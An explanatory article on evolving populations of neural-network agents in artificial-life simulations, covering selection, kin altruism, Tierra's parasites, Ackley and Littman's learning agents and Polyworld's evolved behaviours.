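# Evolving populations of neural-network agents in simulated worlds

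## How a population of neural-network agents evolves

An evolving population of neural-network agents is a group of simulated individuals that feed, breed and die in a shared world, each controlled by its own small neural network. The network multiplies numbers describing the agent's surroundings by other numbers, called weights, and the result determines what the agent does next. Offspring inherit their parent's weights with small random changes. Agents whose weights lead them to food leave more offspring, so the population's behaviour changes over time without a programmer rewriting it.

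Researchers have built such worlds since about 1990, mostly in artificial life, the field that studies living processes by imitating them in software or robots. The worlds appeal to them partly as a way to study evolution. In 1992 the biologist John Maynard Smith, quoted in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024), pointed out that science had only one evolving system to study and would have to look at artificial ones to find general laws. The worlds are also relevant to artificial intelligence because they show when aggression, hoarding, communication, cooperation and restraint appear in agents that nobody designed to have them. They also offer a possible model of present AI systems, as an alternative to the older model of a computer program that copies itself.

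### The cycle

Most of these simulations run the same loop, though they differ in nearly every detail. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), for example, the world is a grid of 100 by 100 squares on which plants sprout at random. At each time step, an agent senses the plants and other agents in the 11-by-11 block of squares around it, including which of those agents are infants or its own offspring. Its network turns this into a probability for each of seven actions (step forward, turn left, turn right, eat, feed a neighbour, reproduce, do nothing), and the program draws one action from those probabilities.

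Whether an agent survives and reproduces depends on its energy. It starts life with 65 units and loses 0.1 units every step, plus 1 more for any action except idling. Eating a plant adds 20. An agent dies when its energy falls below zero. A newborn that wanders without finding food therefore lasts about 60 steps, while one that only idles lasts about 650 and leaves no offspring. An adult with at least 85 units can reproduce, which uses 30 units, as long as the population is below its ceiling of 2,500. The child appears in the nearest empty square with a copy of the parent's weights, and the program adds a random number with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each weight.

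Other worlds add to this loop. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), agents also take increasing damage as they age, and a dead agent's resources fall to the ground where it stood. An agent can benefit from killing another because it can then eat what the victim was carrying. Many newer worlds are also non-episodic, meaning that the experimenter never resets the world or the population, so each generation inherits the landscape the last one left.

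### A network worked by hand

An agent might have two inputs. The first is 1 if food is ahead, and the second is 1 if another agent is ahead; otherwise each is 0. The network multiplies the first input by a weight of 0.6 and the second by a weight of −0.8, then adds the results. If the sum is above zero, the agent steps forward; otherwise it turns away. A mutation might then change the second weight from −0.8 to −0.5.

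| Ahead of the agent | Parent's output | Parent | Mutant's output | Mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 0.6 | steps forward | 0.6 | steps forward |
| Another agent only | −0.8 | turns away | −0.5 | turns away |
| Food and another agent | −0.2 | turns away | 0.1 | steps forward |
| Nothing | 0 | turns away | 0 | turns away |

The parent and the mutant behave alike in three of the four situations. In the fourth, a rival is near the food, and the parent gives the food up while the mutant goes for it. Whether the mutant's behavior is an improvement depends on how scarce food is and whether rivals bite.

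A mutation as large as 0.3 would be rare with errors of the size that Taylor-Davies and colleagues used. The second weight has to rise by 0.2 before anything in the table changes, and random errors of 0.02 typically take about a hundred births to add up to that much. Drawing actions from probabilities removes the sharp cut-off. If the logistic function, a common choice, converts outputs to probabilities, an output of −0.2 gives a 45.0% chance of stepping forward and an output of −0.18 gives 45.5%, so even one small error makes a slight difference that selection can act on. The networks actually used are larger than this one, though still tiny beside a present-day language model. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, gave each agent 2,445 adjustable numbers, and Bejjani and colleagues gave each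 roughly 10,000 to 25,000.

### Three sources of change

An agent can behave differently from its ancestors without having evolved to do so. Inheritance with mutation is one possible source of the difference, and it works only between lives. In the kin-feeding world, an agent's weights stay the same from birth to death, so the mix of individuals changes without any individual improving.

Learning changes an agent's behavior during its lifetime. In Polyworld, a simulated ecology from the 1990s, the connections between an agent's neurons adjust by Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. An agent can also adapt without changing its weights. Hamon and colleagues gave their agents a memory cell that carries numbers from one step to the next, so the same view can lead to different actions depending on what came before. The agents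 in *JaxLife* (2024) adapt in a similar way.

Gradient training by reward is the third source, and the usual one in reinforcement learning. The experimenter sets a numerical reward, such as one point per item of food. An algorithm then estimates which way to change each weight to increase the reward, and changes the weights accordingly. Mutations, by contrast, are not directed toward higher reward. In Neural MMO, a simulated game world, agents learn by reward and, as Bejjani and colleagues note, no generation inherits from an earlier one, so the agents' behavior is not a product of natural selection among them.

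Some experiments combine evolution with learning, which makes it harder to say what evolved. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), 150 agents train by reward for 1,000 episodes, then take a test, and the best 15 breed. Their children inherit the weights the parents had before training. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) let the reward itself evolve. Their agents inherit four numbers, which set how much reward an agent gets for eating, for moving, for seeing prey and for seeing a predator. Every newborn starts with a random network and trains it during its life to collect more of that reward, but doesn't pass the trained network on to its offspring. If prey in this world turn away from predators, they learned to do so during their lives, guided by a reward that evolved.

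Agents trained with rewards tend to score highly, but a high score does not guarantee success against other agents. *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) compared three kinds of agent in one grid world. In the first, mutation and crossover changed the whole network. In the second, reward training changed the later layers during the agent's life. In the third, reward training changed all the layers, though these agents still bred and passed on weights. Both kinds with reward training scored higher than the first during development. When Ge and Cheng froze the networks and set them against one another, the winner depended on the network's design and on which saved network they entered.

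### Selection with and without a score

Some experimenters choose the parents by using a fitness function to score each agent and breeding the highest scorers. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe wheeled robots that were scored on how efficiently they moved around a maze. Within 100 generations, most of them drove without hitting the walls. In survival-based selection there is no score, and agents breed if they gather enough energy and live long enough. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, explain that with a fitness function, experimenters measure success first and the number of offspring depends on it, whereas without one, they can only judge success afterwards by counting offspring. In their example, each robot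 in a swarm broadcasts its genome to any robot nearby. When a robot's allotted time runs out, it randomly picks one of the genomes it has received and starts again with a mutated copy. The program doesn't reward movement, but genomes that make robots travel still spread because a travelling robot meets more of the others.

Experimenters still influence evolution after they remove the fitness score. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) faded out a fitness function over 2,000 generations, and new genetic changes kept accumulating in 7 of 12 runs. But the program also adjusted the harshness of the world to keep the population viable, and reintroduced old genomes when variety ran low. Without either of these aids, more than 90% of runs failed.

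Survival-based selection can strongly favor agents that gain slightly more energy. Suppose an agent uses 1 unit of energy per step and gains 2. It stores the remaining unit, so if a birth requires 30 stored units, it reproduces every 30 steps. A mutant that gains 2.2 units stores 1.2 per step and reproduces every 25 steps. If the two lines start at equal size and no agents die, then in 300 steps the ordinary line doubles 10 times and grows 1,024-fold, while the mutant line doubles 12 times and grows 4,096-fold. The mutant line is then four times as large, although its agents gain only 10% more energy per step. A mutant line that started as one agent in a thousand would equal the ordinary line in size after about 1,500 steps.

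No simulated world has room for that many doublings. Food runs short or the population reaches its ceiling, and the lines then compete for the places that deaths leave open. The better earners still gain ground, but how fast depends on which agents die. The calculation also leaves out luck, which matters a good deal at the start because a lone mutant can starve before it reproduces, however good its weights.

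### Hamilton's rule

Selection of this kind ought to weed out any agent that gives its food away, and yet agents that do so sometimes spread. The standard explanation is that the recipient may carry the same inherited tendency to give. W. D. Hamilton put this into a formula in 1964. Let *c* be the number of offspring the helper loses by helping and *b* the number the recipient gains. Let *r* be their relatedness, which is how much more likely the two are to share inherited traits than two agents drawn at random. Help spreads when

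*rb* > *c*.

If helping leaves the helper with 1 fewer offspring and the recipient with 3 more, and their relatedness is one half, then *rb* is 1.5. This exceeds the helper's loss of 1, so the tendency to help spreads. At a relatedness of one quarter, *rb* is 0.75 and the tendency declines. Floreano and Keller use "altruism" only for acts like this one, which lower the actor's own reproduction, and "cooperation" for acts that benefit both sides.

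In the kin-feeding world, a child is a slightly altered copy of a single parent, so Taylor-Davies and colleagues put *r* close to 1. Feeding one's own infant should then spread wherever a meal would benefit the infant more than the parent. Both benefits are hard to measure. Taylor-Davies and colleagues estimated the infant's benefit by comparing the lifespans of fed and unfed infants, which is reasonable but imperfect, since a fed infant may also have been born in a richer spot.

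Researchers have long disputed how widely Hamilton's rule holds. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, reports agreement that the classical form works where the effects of helping are linear and independent, so that each act adds the same amount whatever else happens. Feeding may well break that condition, because a first meal can save a starving infant and a fifth may do nothing. Van Veelen's general version adds terms for such cases, each with its own benefit and measure of relatedness. A common remedy is to fit *b* and *c* statistically to the births of one generation. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, objects that this predicts nothing, because anyone doing the fitting already knows whether the trait increased. The rule is most useful to an experimenter who can change *b*, *c* or *r* separately and observe how the population responds,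 as a simulation allows.

### Showing that a trait evolved

To show that parental care evolved in a simulated world, and why, an experimenter needs a measure of care, repeated runs, and a comparison run without the suspected cause. Watching alone is not enough, because an observer can easily see parents caring for their young.

To measure how selectively agents fed their own offspring, Taylor-Davies and colleagues took the share of meals that went to offspring and subtracted the share of encounters in which the agent was facing its own offspring. The subtraction matters because slow-moving infants stay near their parents and would get more of the food even if the parents had no preference. If 60% of meals go to offspring and 50% of encounters are with offspring, the selectivity is 0.1, and only that difference is evidence of preference. Background facts also matter, and Winfield asks for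 the population size, the number of generations, the fitness function, the method of selection and any learning during life.

Researchers repeat an experiment by running it again from a new seed, the number that fixes every random event in a run. Kanagawa and Doya ran their standard world from five seeds. In two of those runs, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators, the reverse of fear, and an experimenter with only one of those two runs would have published the opposite conclusion. Hamon and colleagues lost the population in three of five runs and based their main analysis on one surviving run. A single run can show that a behaviour can evolve, but it gives little evidence of how often it does. Repeated tests of the same run do not count as separate runs. Ge and Cheng ran 198 evaluation jobs on networks from 18 training runs, but counted only three independent runs for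 each of their six conditions.

The comparison run is the hardest part to get right. Taylor-Davies and colleagues repeated their experiment with agents that could not recognise their own offspring, and again with children born at random places on the grid, using 20 seeds for every setting. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit of being fed and the amount of feeding. Random birthplaces weakened it more, so living near kin mattered more than recognising them. Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with pits that drained 10 units of energy from an agent, and fear of the pits did not evolve. They attribute the difference to the predators' active hunting, but the pits were less deadly as well as motionless, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Sharma's test of chemical signals is better controlled. In the control runs, agents spent the full energy needed to release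 a chemical and the program then discarded it, so the chemical itself was the only difference. The agents' behaviour was equally complex with and without it.

Researchers can even remove selection from a simulation. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, recorded the time of every birth and death in ten Polyworld runs, then replayed each run with births and deaths at the same times but chose at random which agents reproduced and which died. The complexity of the agents' neural activity also rose in the replays, more slowly at first, but by about step 7,000 it had overtaken the complexity in the runs with selection.

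## Tierra's self-copying programs and the first neural agents, 1990–1992

The proceedings of the Second Artificial Life Conference, held in 1990, contain two designs for evolution inside a computer. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wrote a short self-copying program whose descendants competed for computer memory. David Ackley and Michael Littman, of the telephone research company Bellcore, built a grid world in which agents with neural networks looked for food and avoided predators. Neither design used a fitness function. The main difference was that Ray's programs had to copy themselves, while Ackley and Littman's simulator copied an agent's genome when the agent bred.

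Ray considered it essential that Tierra's programs copy themselves. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that a programmer who writes the copying mechanism also fixes in advance how selection works. Organisms that copy themselves are free to "invent their own fitness functions", and may find ways of exploiting one another that the programmer never thought of.

### Tierra's world

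Ray named his system Tierra, the Spanish word for Earth. It is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, so its programs cannot escape and spread as viruses. Simulating the computer also let Ray design a machine language that tolerates mutation. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change stops a program from working. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, each five bits long, so flipping a bit always produces another valid instruction. Its programs also find pieces of code by pattern instead of by numbered address. Each jump instruction is followed by a short pattern of 0s and 1s. The computer searches outward through memory for the complementary pattern, with the 0s and 1s swapped, and continues running the program from there.

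Tierra's programs share a memory that holds 60,000 instructions. Each program has sole permission to write in its own block and in a second block, where it builds its offspring. But any program can read another's block and run the instructions in it.

Processor time takes the place of food. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the system runs each processor in turn for a short slice of time. If all slices are equal, short programs reproduce faster because they have less to copy. Ray could remove that advantage by making each slice proportional to the program's length.

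A queue, which Ray called the reaper, determines which programs die. New programs join at the bottom, and once the memory is about 80% full, the system starts removing programs from the top. A program that makes an error moves up a place unless the one ahead has made more errors. The chance of death therefore rises with age, and faulty programs tend to die sooner.

Mutations come from three sources. The system flips a random bit in memory for about every 10,000 instructions it executes. It also makes one copying error in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions it copies, so roughly 3% to 8% of the copies of an 80-instruction program contain an error. Finally, instructions occasionally misfire, so one that should add 1 might add 2 or nothing. Longer programs are more likely to be copied with errors. Two populations died out soon after their most common programs had grown to between 700 and 1,400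 instructions, probably because hardly any copies were accurate by then.

Every run began with a single program of 80 instructions, which Ray wrote by hand to test the simulator. The program finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one position from the other to get its length. It then reserves a block of memory of that length and calls its copying routine, which copies the program into the block one instruction at a time. When the copy is complete, the program releases it to run on its own processor and starts making another. Each copy after the first takes 813 executed instructions. After about 400,000 instructions, some 375 programs fill the memory to the level at which the reaper starts operating.

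### Parasites and their successors

Several kinds of program evolved from this ancestor. They differ in whose copying code they run and whose processor time they use.

| Program | Length | Copying code | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | its own | its own |
| Parasite | 45 | a host's | its own |
| Resistant host | 79 | its own | its own |
| Later parasite | 51 | a resistant host's | its own |
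| Hyper-parasite | 80 | its own | its own and parasites' |
| Social program | 61 | its own, with a neighbour's help | its own |
| Cheater | 27 | a social program's | its own and social programs' |

A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. The ancestor program marks its end with the pattern 1110 and the start of its copying code with 1100. If a mutation changes the third digit of 1100, the two marks become identical, and the program treats the start of its copying code as its end. It then calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions.

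The offspring is a parasite, with no copying code of its own. When it calls for that code, the computer searches the surrounding memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away, and may find a neighbour's. The parasite's processor then runs the neighbour's code. Because the processor still holds the parasite's position and length, the code copies the parasite.

The parasite takes no processor time from its host and harms it only by competing with it. When all programs get equal slices of processor time, the parasite competes well because it is shorter. But as hosts become scarce, most parasites end up too far from any copying code. Their calls to that code fail, and the errors move them up the reaper queue. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

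Some programs of 79 instructions resisted parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it multiplied briefly and then disappeared, but between two ancestors it persisted indefinitely. A parasite of 51 instructions later overcame this resistance. Seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced one of the original 45. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length against the resistant program and all of them failed, so length alone does not explain the success.

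Hyper-parasites take processor time from parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, control then passes to other instructions in the hyper-parasite instead of returning to the parasite. These instructions replace the parasite's position and length, stored in its processor, with the hyper-parasite's own, so the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on.

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of very similar programs. Social programs, which can reproduce only beside others like themselves, then took over. When a social program re-examines itself, it jumps to a pattern that marks the end of a program. The computer finds that pattern in the neighbour just before it in memory, and execution continues from there into the start of the social program. A cheater sits between two social programs and intercepts the jump. It puts its own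 position and length into the processor before passing control on, so the social program copies the cheater instead of itself.

In a later paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray puts the whole sequence at a billion executed instructions, which would take about three and a half days on the laptop he used to develop the system.

### Selfish and social programs

The evidence for these relationships is good because Ray could test them separately. He saved programs as they evolved and could run chosen ones together in a fresh memory with mutation switched off. In one test, programs of 20 different lengths competed, and only the eight shortest remained after 30 million instructions. When Ray added the 45-instruction parasite to the same mixture and ran it for a similar time, 15 of the original 20 lengths remained. This suggests that parasites can stop a few hosts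 from taking over, though it rests on one run with the parasite and one without.

How easily selfishness evolved depended on the rules. Ray points out that the operating system and the instruction set determine which interactions are possible. If Tierra had stopped programs from running each other's code, no parasite of this kind could have reproduced. Tierra therefore shows that exploitation can evolve quickly, and from a tiny change, where the rules allow it, but not how often the rules allow it in other systems.

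The social programs are a less clear case. Ray thinks they evolved because the hyper-parasites had left a population of close relatives. He also suggests that they benefit directly from being 24% shorter than the ancestor. They save space partly by using three-digit patterns instead of four-digit ones, and catching one another's jumps helps them manage with so few patterns. If each program gains from the arrangement, it is cooperation rather than altruism, and Hamilton's rule isn't needed to explain why it spread. Relatedness still matters mechanically, because a jump fails unless a similar program lies just before the one making it.

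Ray also cut up the ancestor to make two programs that could reproduce only together. So mutual dependence can be stable in Tierra, but Ray did not know whether it ever evolves there without help.

Nearly everything that selection improved in Tierra had to do with copying. At the end of one run of fifteen billion instructions, Ray found a program that did the work of its copying loop three times in each pass, a technique human programmers also use, which saved most of the checking and jumping back. But a Tierran program has no senses through which hunger or a rival could change what it does. It goes through much the same steps each time, and its effect on its neighbours depends on what code happens to lie nearby. Studying when agents attack, share or hold back requires agents that respond to their circumstances.

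### Ackley and Littman's agents

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) gave their agents senses and neural networks. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe the world as a grid where agents move among food, predators and hiding places. An agent senses what lies within its visual range and how much energy it has. Its only action is to step to one of the four neighbouring squares, where it may eat or be eaten by a predator, depending on what is there. Agents die and breed according to their energy, as in the later worlds, and a child's genome is either a mutated copy of one parent's genome or a mixture of the genomes of two nearby agents.

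Each agent has two networks. The action network chooses the next step, and the evaluation network scores how good the agent's current situation is. The genome sets the weights of both networks at birth. The evaluation weights stay fixed for life, while the action weights change through reinforcement learning.

The reward for this learning comes from inside the agent. It is the change in the evaluation network's output from one step to the next. If the output is 0.3 when food is two squares away and rises to 0.5 after the agent steps toward it, the reward is 0.2, and the algorithm changes the action weights to make that step more likely in similar situations. If the output falls, the step becomes less likely.

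An inherited evaluation network can give an agent far more guidance than selection alone. Nolfi and Floreano (1999) point out in *Learning and Evolution* that selection acts on a single number for a whole life, the number of offspring, while an agent's senses supply information all the time. Evolution can shape the evaluation network to turn that information into a reward.

An agent's offspring inherit the weights it was born with, so what it learned is lost when it dies. In a separate experiment, which Kevin Kelly describes in his book *Out of Control*, Ackley and Littman had about a million small programs work on a set problem. In one version, offspring inherited the improvements their parents had acquired, and this version found solutions almost twice as good on hard problems. The programs didn't have to find food or avoid predators, so the experiment doesn't show that inheriting learned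 behaviour would have helped the agents in the grid world.

### Learning, evolution and extinction

To separate the effects of learning and evolution, Ackley and Littman compared populations that did both, populations that only evolved and populations that only learned. They measured roughly how long a population lasted before it died out, averaged over many runs. Populations that did both lasted longest, those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. Mitchell and Forrest report this order but not the times.

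Evolution alone probably did poorly partly because it acts slowly. A population of inept agents has to survive until useful mutations appear and spread, whereas learning can improve the agents already alive. The measure also favours whatever helps early on, since a population that starves in its first generations never gets the chance to evolve. The populations with both learning and evolution did best, so the result doesn't mean that evolution adds little in the long run.

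Ackley and Littman found that in early generations, the genes for evaluating nearness to food varied little between agents, while the genes for the starting action weights for approaching food varied more. Later the pattern reversed. Genes that matter for survival tend to vary little, because agents with harmful mutations in them leave fewer offspring. So survival seems to have depended at first on rating nearness to food highly, which allowed an agent to learn to approach food, and later on approaching food from birth.

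Ackley and Littman saw this as a case of the Baldwin effect, which James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. Learning helps agents survive when their genes supply only part of a useful behaviour, and this gives mutation time to supply the rest. Selection then favours agents that need to learn less, because an agent gathers less food while it is still learning.

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had shown in 1987 how much learning could help evolution in a much simpler model. Their networks had 20 connections, each present or absent, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations worked. Genes could fix a connection or leave it open, and each network had 1,000 guesses at the open ones. A network with ten connections correctly fixed and ten open has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success with each guess, and a 62% chance over its lifetime. With only five open, it needs 32 guesses on average. Every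 correct gene therefore brings some benefit, and evolution can build up the answer gradually. Without learning, a network with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, and evolution never found the answer.

Ackley and Littman's result is less certain than this. Their evidence is a change in the set of genes that varied, and Mitchell and Forrest note that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

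### Why inherited goals can drift

The same process can cause the evaluation network to drift away from what helps an agent survive. Once agents approach food from birth, a mutation that makes the evaluation network rate food less highly does little immediate harm. Selection therefore no longer removes such mutations efficiently, and they accumulate by chance. An agent might then behave well even though its learning pushes it toward worse behavior.

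Selection acts on the evaluation network only through what the agent does before it breeds or dies, so the extent of the drift depends on how fast agents learn. Suppose agents breed by step 100, and a faulty evaluation network needs 1,000 steps of learning to stop an agent from approaching food. The fault then barely reduces the agent's number of offspring, so it can spread. If learning does the same damage in 20 steps, the agent may starve before it breeds, and selection removes the fault.

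Learning can also help when its goal seems irrelevant. Nolfi and colleagues selected agents for how much food they ate, but trained them during life to predict what they would sense after their next move. In each generation, the best 20 of 100 agents left five offspring each, which inherited none of the learned changes. Over ten repetitions, these populations improved faster and ate more than populations that did not learn. Nolfi and Floreano explain that selection favoured agents with starting weights from which learning to predict also improved their search for food.

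Inman Harvey offered a simpler explanation. Mutation slightly disrupts a well-adapted network, and almost any training might happen to undo part of the damage. Nolfi tested this by teaching prediction to agents whose ancestors had never learned. Their ability to find food fell significantly, although mutation had disturbed their weights too. Learning to predict therefore helped only agents whose inherited weights had evolved alongside it, and even they got somewhat worse at finding food late in life.

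An evaluation network is therefore hard to interpret on its own. One that gives food a low score may be a harmless leftover, a growing fault, or part of a combination that works. The prey that evolved the reverse of fear in Kanagawa and Doya's much later experiment are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Social behaviour in the grid world

Unlike Tierra's programs, Ackley and Littman's agents could respond to their circumstances, but they had few ways to help or harm one another. An agent could only step in one of four directions, so it had no separate way to feed a neighbour or send a signal. It could affect others by eating food they needed, and Kelly describes agents "chomping each other" in the video that Ackley showed at the 1990 conference. However, the comparison of survival times doesn't show whether aggression spread because it benefited the aggressors.

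In an informal experiment, Ackley noticed a couple of resources that an evolved population wasn't using, and edited the agents' genes so that they would use them. According to *Out of Control*, the edited agents did better individually than any before them, but their populations were always smaller. They never died out, though Ackley doubted that they could last more than 300 generations. Kelly took this as evidence that what is best for an individual need not be best for its species.

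The general point is sound, because survival-based selection acts on differences between agents within a population and gives no direct advantage to a larger or safer population. But the experiment doesn't establish why the numbers fell. The edited agents may have used up food that would have supported more of them, or Ackley's changes may have harmed them in some way that didn't appear in individual scores. An experiment on the evolution of selfishness would also need to show the gene for greater consumption arising by mutation and spreading, which didn't happen here.

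Dyer (1994), in *Toward Synthesizing Artificial Neural Networks that Exhibit Cooperative Intelligent Behavior*, listed social grouping, combat, food storage and parenting among the animal behaviours that researchers had yet to reproduce in neural-network agents, whether by design, learning or evolution.

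## Polyworld and the behaviours that evolved in it, 1992–1995

Larry Yaeger built Polyworld at Apple Computer in the early 1990s. Two of the behaviours on Dyer's list, combat and social grouping, appeared in it. In *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, Yaeger (1994) describes agents that see in colour, breed with partners, attack one another and eat dead agents. He mainly wanted to find out whether complex survival strategies would evolve without anyone programming them. He also hoped that evolving nervous systems in an ecology would be a route to artificial intelligence.

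Polyworld is a flat plane on which food grows at random places. Barriers can divide it into regions. The experimenter can make the edges act as walls, wrap around to the opposite side, or drop away so that any agent crossing them dies. The largest early runs had over 300 agents with up to about 200 neurons each, and each time step took about 13 seconds to compute. Agents lived for about 500 steps and had their first offspring after about 100, so 500 generations took about a week.

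### Genes for the body and the wiring

Each gene is a number from 0 to 255, which the program converts to a value within a range set by the experimenter. If size can range from 1 to 3, for example, a gene of 128 gives a size of about 2. Eight genes describe the agent's body and life history: its size, strength, top speed, green colouring, lifespan, mutation rate, number of crossover points and the share of its energy that it gives to each child. Crossover points are the places where the program switches between the two parents' genomes when it makes a child.

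Large agents can store more energy and do more damage in a fight, but they use more energy to move. Strength multiplies both the damage an agent does and all the energy it uses. Yaeger designed these trade-offs so that small agents that use little energy and large, aggressive ones might both survive.

All the other genes describe the neural network, which has five input groups of neurons, seven output groups and usually one to five internal groups. Genes set how many excitatory neurons (which raise the activity of the neurons they connect to) and inhibitory neurons (which lower it) each internal group has. For each pair of groups, a gene called connection density sets what share of the possible connections the program makes. If one group has 8 excitatory neurons, the next has 10 and the density is 0.25, the program makes 20 of the 80 possible connections. Another gene sets how orderly those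 connections are. At one extreme, neighbouring neurons connect to neighbouring neurons, and at the other, the program connects them at random.

Before an agent is born, the program sets the strengths of its neural connections at random instead of reading them from these genes, then feeds the network images of random noise while the connections adjust. In an early version of Polyworld, the genome listed every strength, which took 40,000 genes for a network of 200 neurons. The later scheme can describe a network of up to 185 neurons with 2,146 genes.

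A child therefore inherits neither what its parents learned nor the connection strengths they were born with. In Ackley and Littman's world, by contrast, the genome set the connection strengths at birth. Two Polyworld agents with identical genomes can start life with different strengths, so selection can preserve only wiring that tends to work from many random starting points.

### How the network computes and learns

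At each time step, every neuron adds up the signals reaching it. If *a*ⱼ is the activity of neuron j and *s*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from j to i, the total input to neuron i is

*x*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ

Each neuron also has a bias, which works like a connection from a neuron that is always fully active. The logistic function then turns the total into a new activity between 0 and 1, with the constant α setting how sharply it rises:

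*a*ᵢ(new) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α*x*ᵢ))

Finally, the connection itself changes by Hebbian learning:

*s*ᵢⱼ(new) = *s*ᵢⱼ + η(*a*ᵢ(new) − 0.5)(*a*ⱼ − 0.5)

Here η is the learning rate, which the genes set separately for each pair of groups, usually between 0 and 0.2. Suppose η is 0.1 and the sending neuron has an activity of 0.9. If the receiving neuron then reaches 0.8, the connection gains 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.012, and if it reaches only 0.2, the connection loses the same amount. A connection also strengthens when both activities are below 0.5, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

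This learning rule works the same way whether the agent has just found food or been bitten. Agents in Polyworld learn regularities in their experience, and whether this helps them depends on the wiring they inherited. Evolution can also turn learning off in part of the network by setting the learning rate there to zero, which leaves a fixed, instinctive response.

### Vision and the seven behaviours

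The program draws the world from each agent's position as an image of 22 by 22 pixels, then keeps only one row, just above the middle. Since agents can't leave the ground, Yaeger judged that the rest of the image would add little. The program averages this row into however many red, green and blue input neurons the agent has, typically between 1 and 16 of each. If an agent has 11 red neurons, each one averages the red values of two pixels. The only other inputs are the agent's current health and a random number.

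Each of the seven output neurons controls one behaviour.

| Behaviour | Effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | takes energy from food | the agent overlaps food and the output passes a threshold |
| Mate | produces a child | two agents overlap and both their outputs pass a threshold |
| Fight | drains another agent's health | the agents overlap and the attacker's output passes a threshold |
| Move | carries the agent forward | no barrier in the way |
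| Turn | changes its direction | none |
| Focus | widens or narrows its field of view | none |
| Light | brightens or dims the front of its body | none |

Two of these outputs also colour the agent's body. It looks bluer as its mating neuron becomes more active and redder as its fighting neuron does. Other agents can see these colours, so an agent could in principle evolve to avoid red neighbours or approach blue ones. An aggressive agent cannot hide its colour, although a harmless one could evolve the same shade of green as a dangerous one. Yaeger had not seen any such mimicry.

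### Two stores of energy

Every behaviour uses energy in proportion to the activity of its output neuron. Every neuron and connection also uses energy. Agents hold energy in two stores, health and food value. Eating refills both and activity drains both, but an attack drains only the victim's health. An agent dies when its health reaches zero, and its body becomes food with whatever food value it had left.

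Suppose an agent has 80 units of health and 80 units of food value, held in separate stores. An attack that takes 80 units of health kills it and leaves 80 units of food. If agents had only one store, an attacker would have to empty it to kill, and there would be nothing left to eat. The damage is the product of the attacker's size, strength, current health and the activity of its fighting neuron, so an attack does little damage if any of these is very low.

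Yaeger gave agents in Polyworld both the means to prey on each other and a reason to do it. When and how often they killed is therefore more informative than the fact that some evolved to kill.

Breeding is also built into Polyworld, so its agents don't copy themselves, which Ray thought essential. Yaeger replied that a giraffe with a longer neck leaves more offspring because of its neck, not because of how its genes are copied. That is a fair defence for studying behaviour, though Yaeger accepted that a fixed genetic code limits how far evolution can go.

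### From a score to survival

A population of random agents may die out before any of them can feed and breed reliably. To get a run started, Polyworld could keep the population above a set minimum. When the population fell below that number, the program either made a new random agent or bred two agents from a list of the highest scorers so far. Occasionally it brought back an unchanged copy of the highest-scoring agent so far. The fitness function used for scoring rewarded eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy left.

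Once a population replaced its dead by mating, it no longer needed this help, and selection was based on survival from then on. Yaeger tracked the change by dividing the number of agents born to parents by the total number born or created, a ratio that starts at zero and approaches one in a successful run. Some runs sustained themselves from the first random population. Others never did, and Yaeger counted them as failures.

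The score could have influenced later evolution, because a population that begins to sustain itself already consists of agents the score favoured. For this reason, Yaeger and colleagues later stopped using it and instead reduced the energy agents used when the population shrank.

### Joggers and edge runners

Several kinds of behaviour appeared repeatedly. Yaeger called each group of agents that behaved alike a "species", although he had not compared their genes.

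The first population to sustain itself consisted of "frenetic joggers". They ran straight ahead at full speed, with their eating and mating neurons always active. Their world had no barriers, its edges wrapped around, and it held enough food and mates that they ran into both by accident. More complicated behaviour would have used energy for little benefit. The start-up score also rewarded almost exactly this behaviour, so it may have contributed, though Yaeger does not report whether that run needed it.

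"Edge runners" spent their lives circling the edge of a walled world. Once many agents did this, the route became a good place to live, because runners that died there left food for the others. A runner could meet mates by going a little faster or slower than the rest, turning round, or stopping. The captions in *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger's later collection of recordings, describe one run in which edge runners bred so fast that they filled the world to its population limit. The program then blocked further births, which kept agents with other habits from reproducing.

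Their descendants evolved to run for most of their lives and then stop near the end, when they could mate with passing runners and have three or four offspring. It isn't clear how they timed this. Agents have no input for their age, so the change may have followed a fall in health or a gradual shift in their neural connections as they learned.

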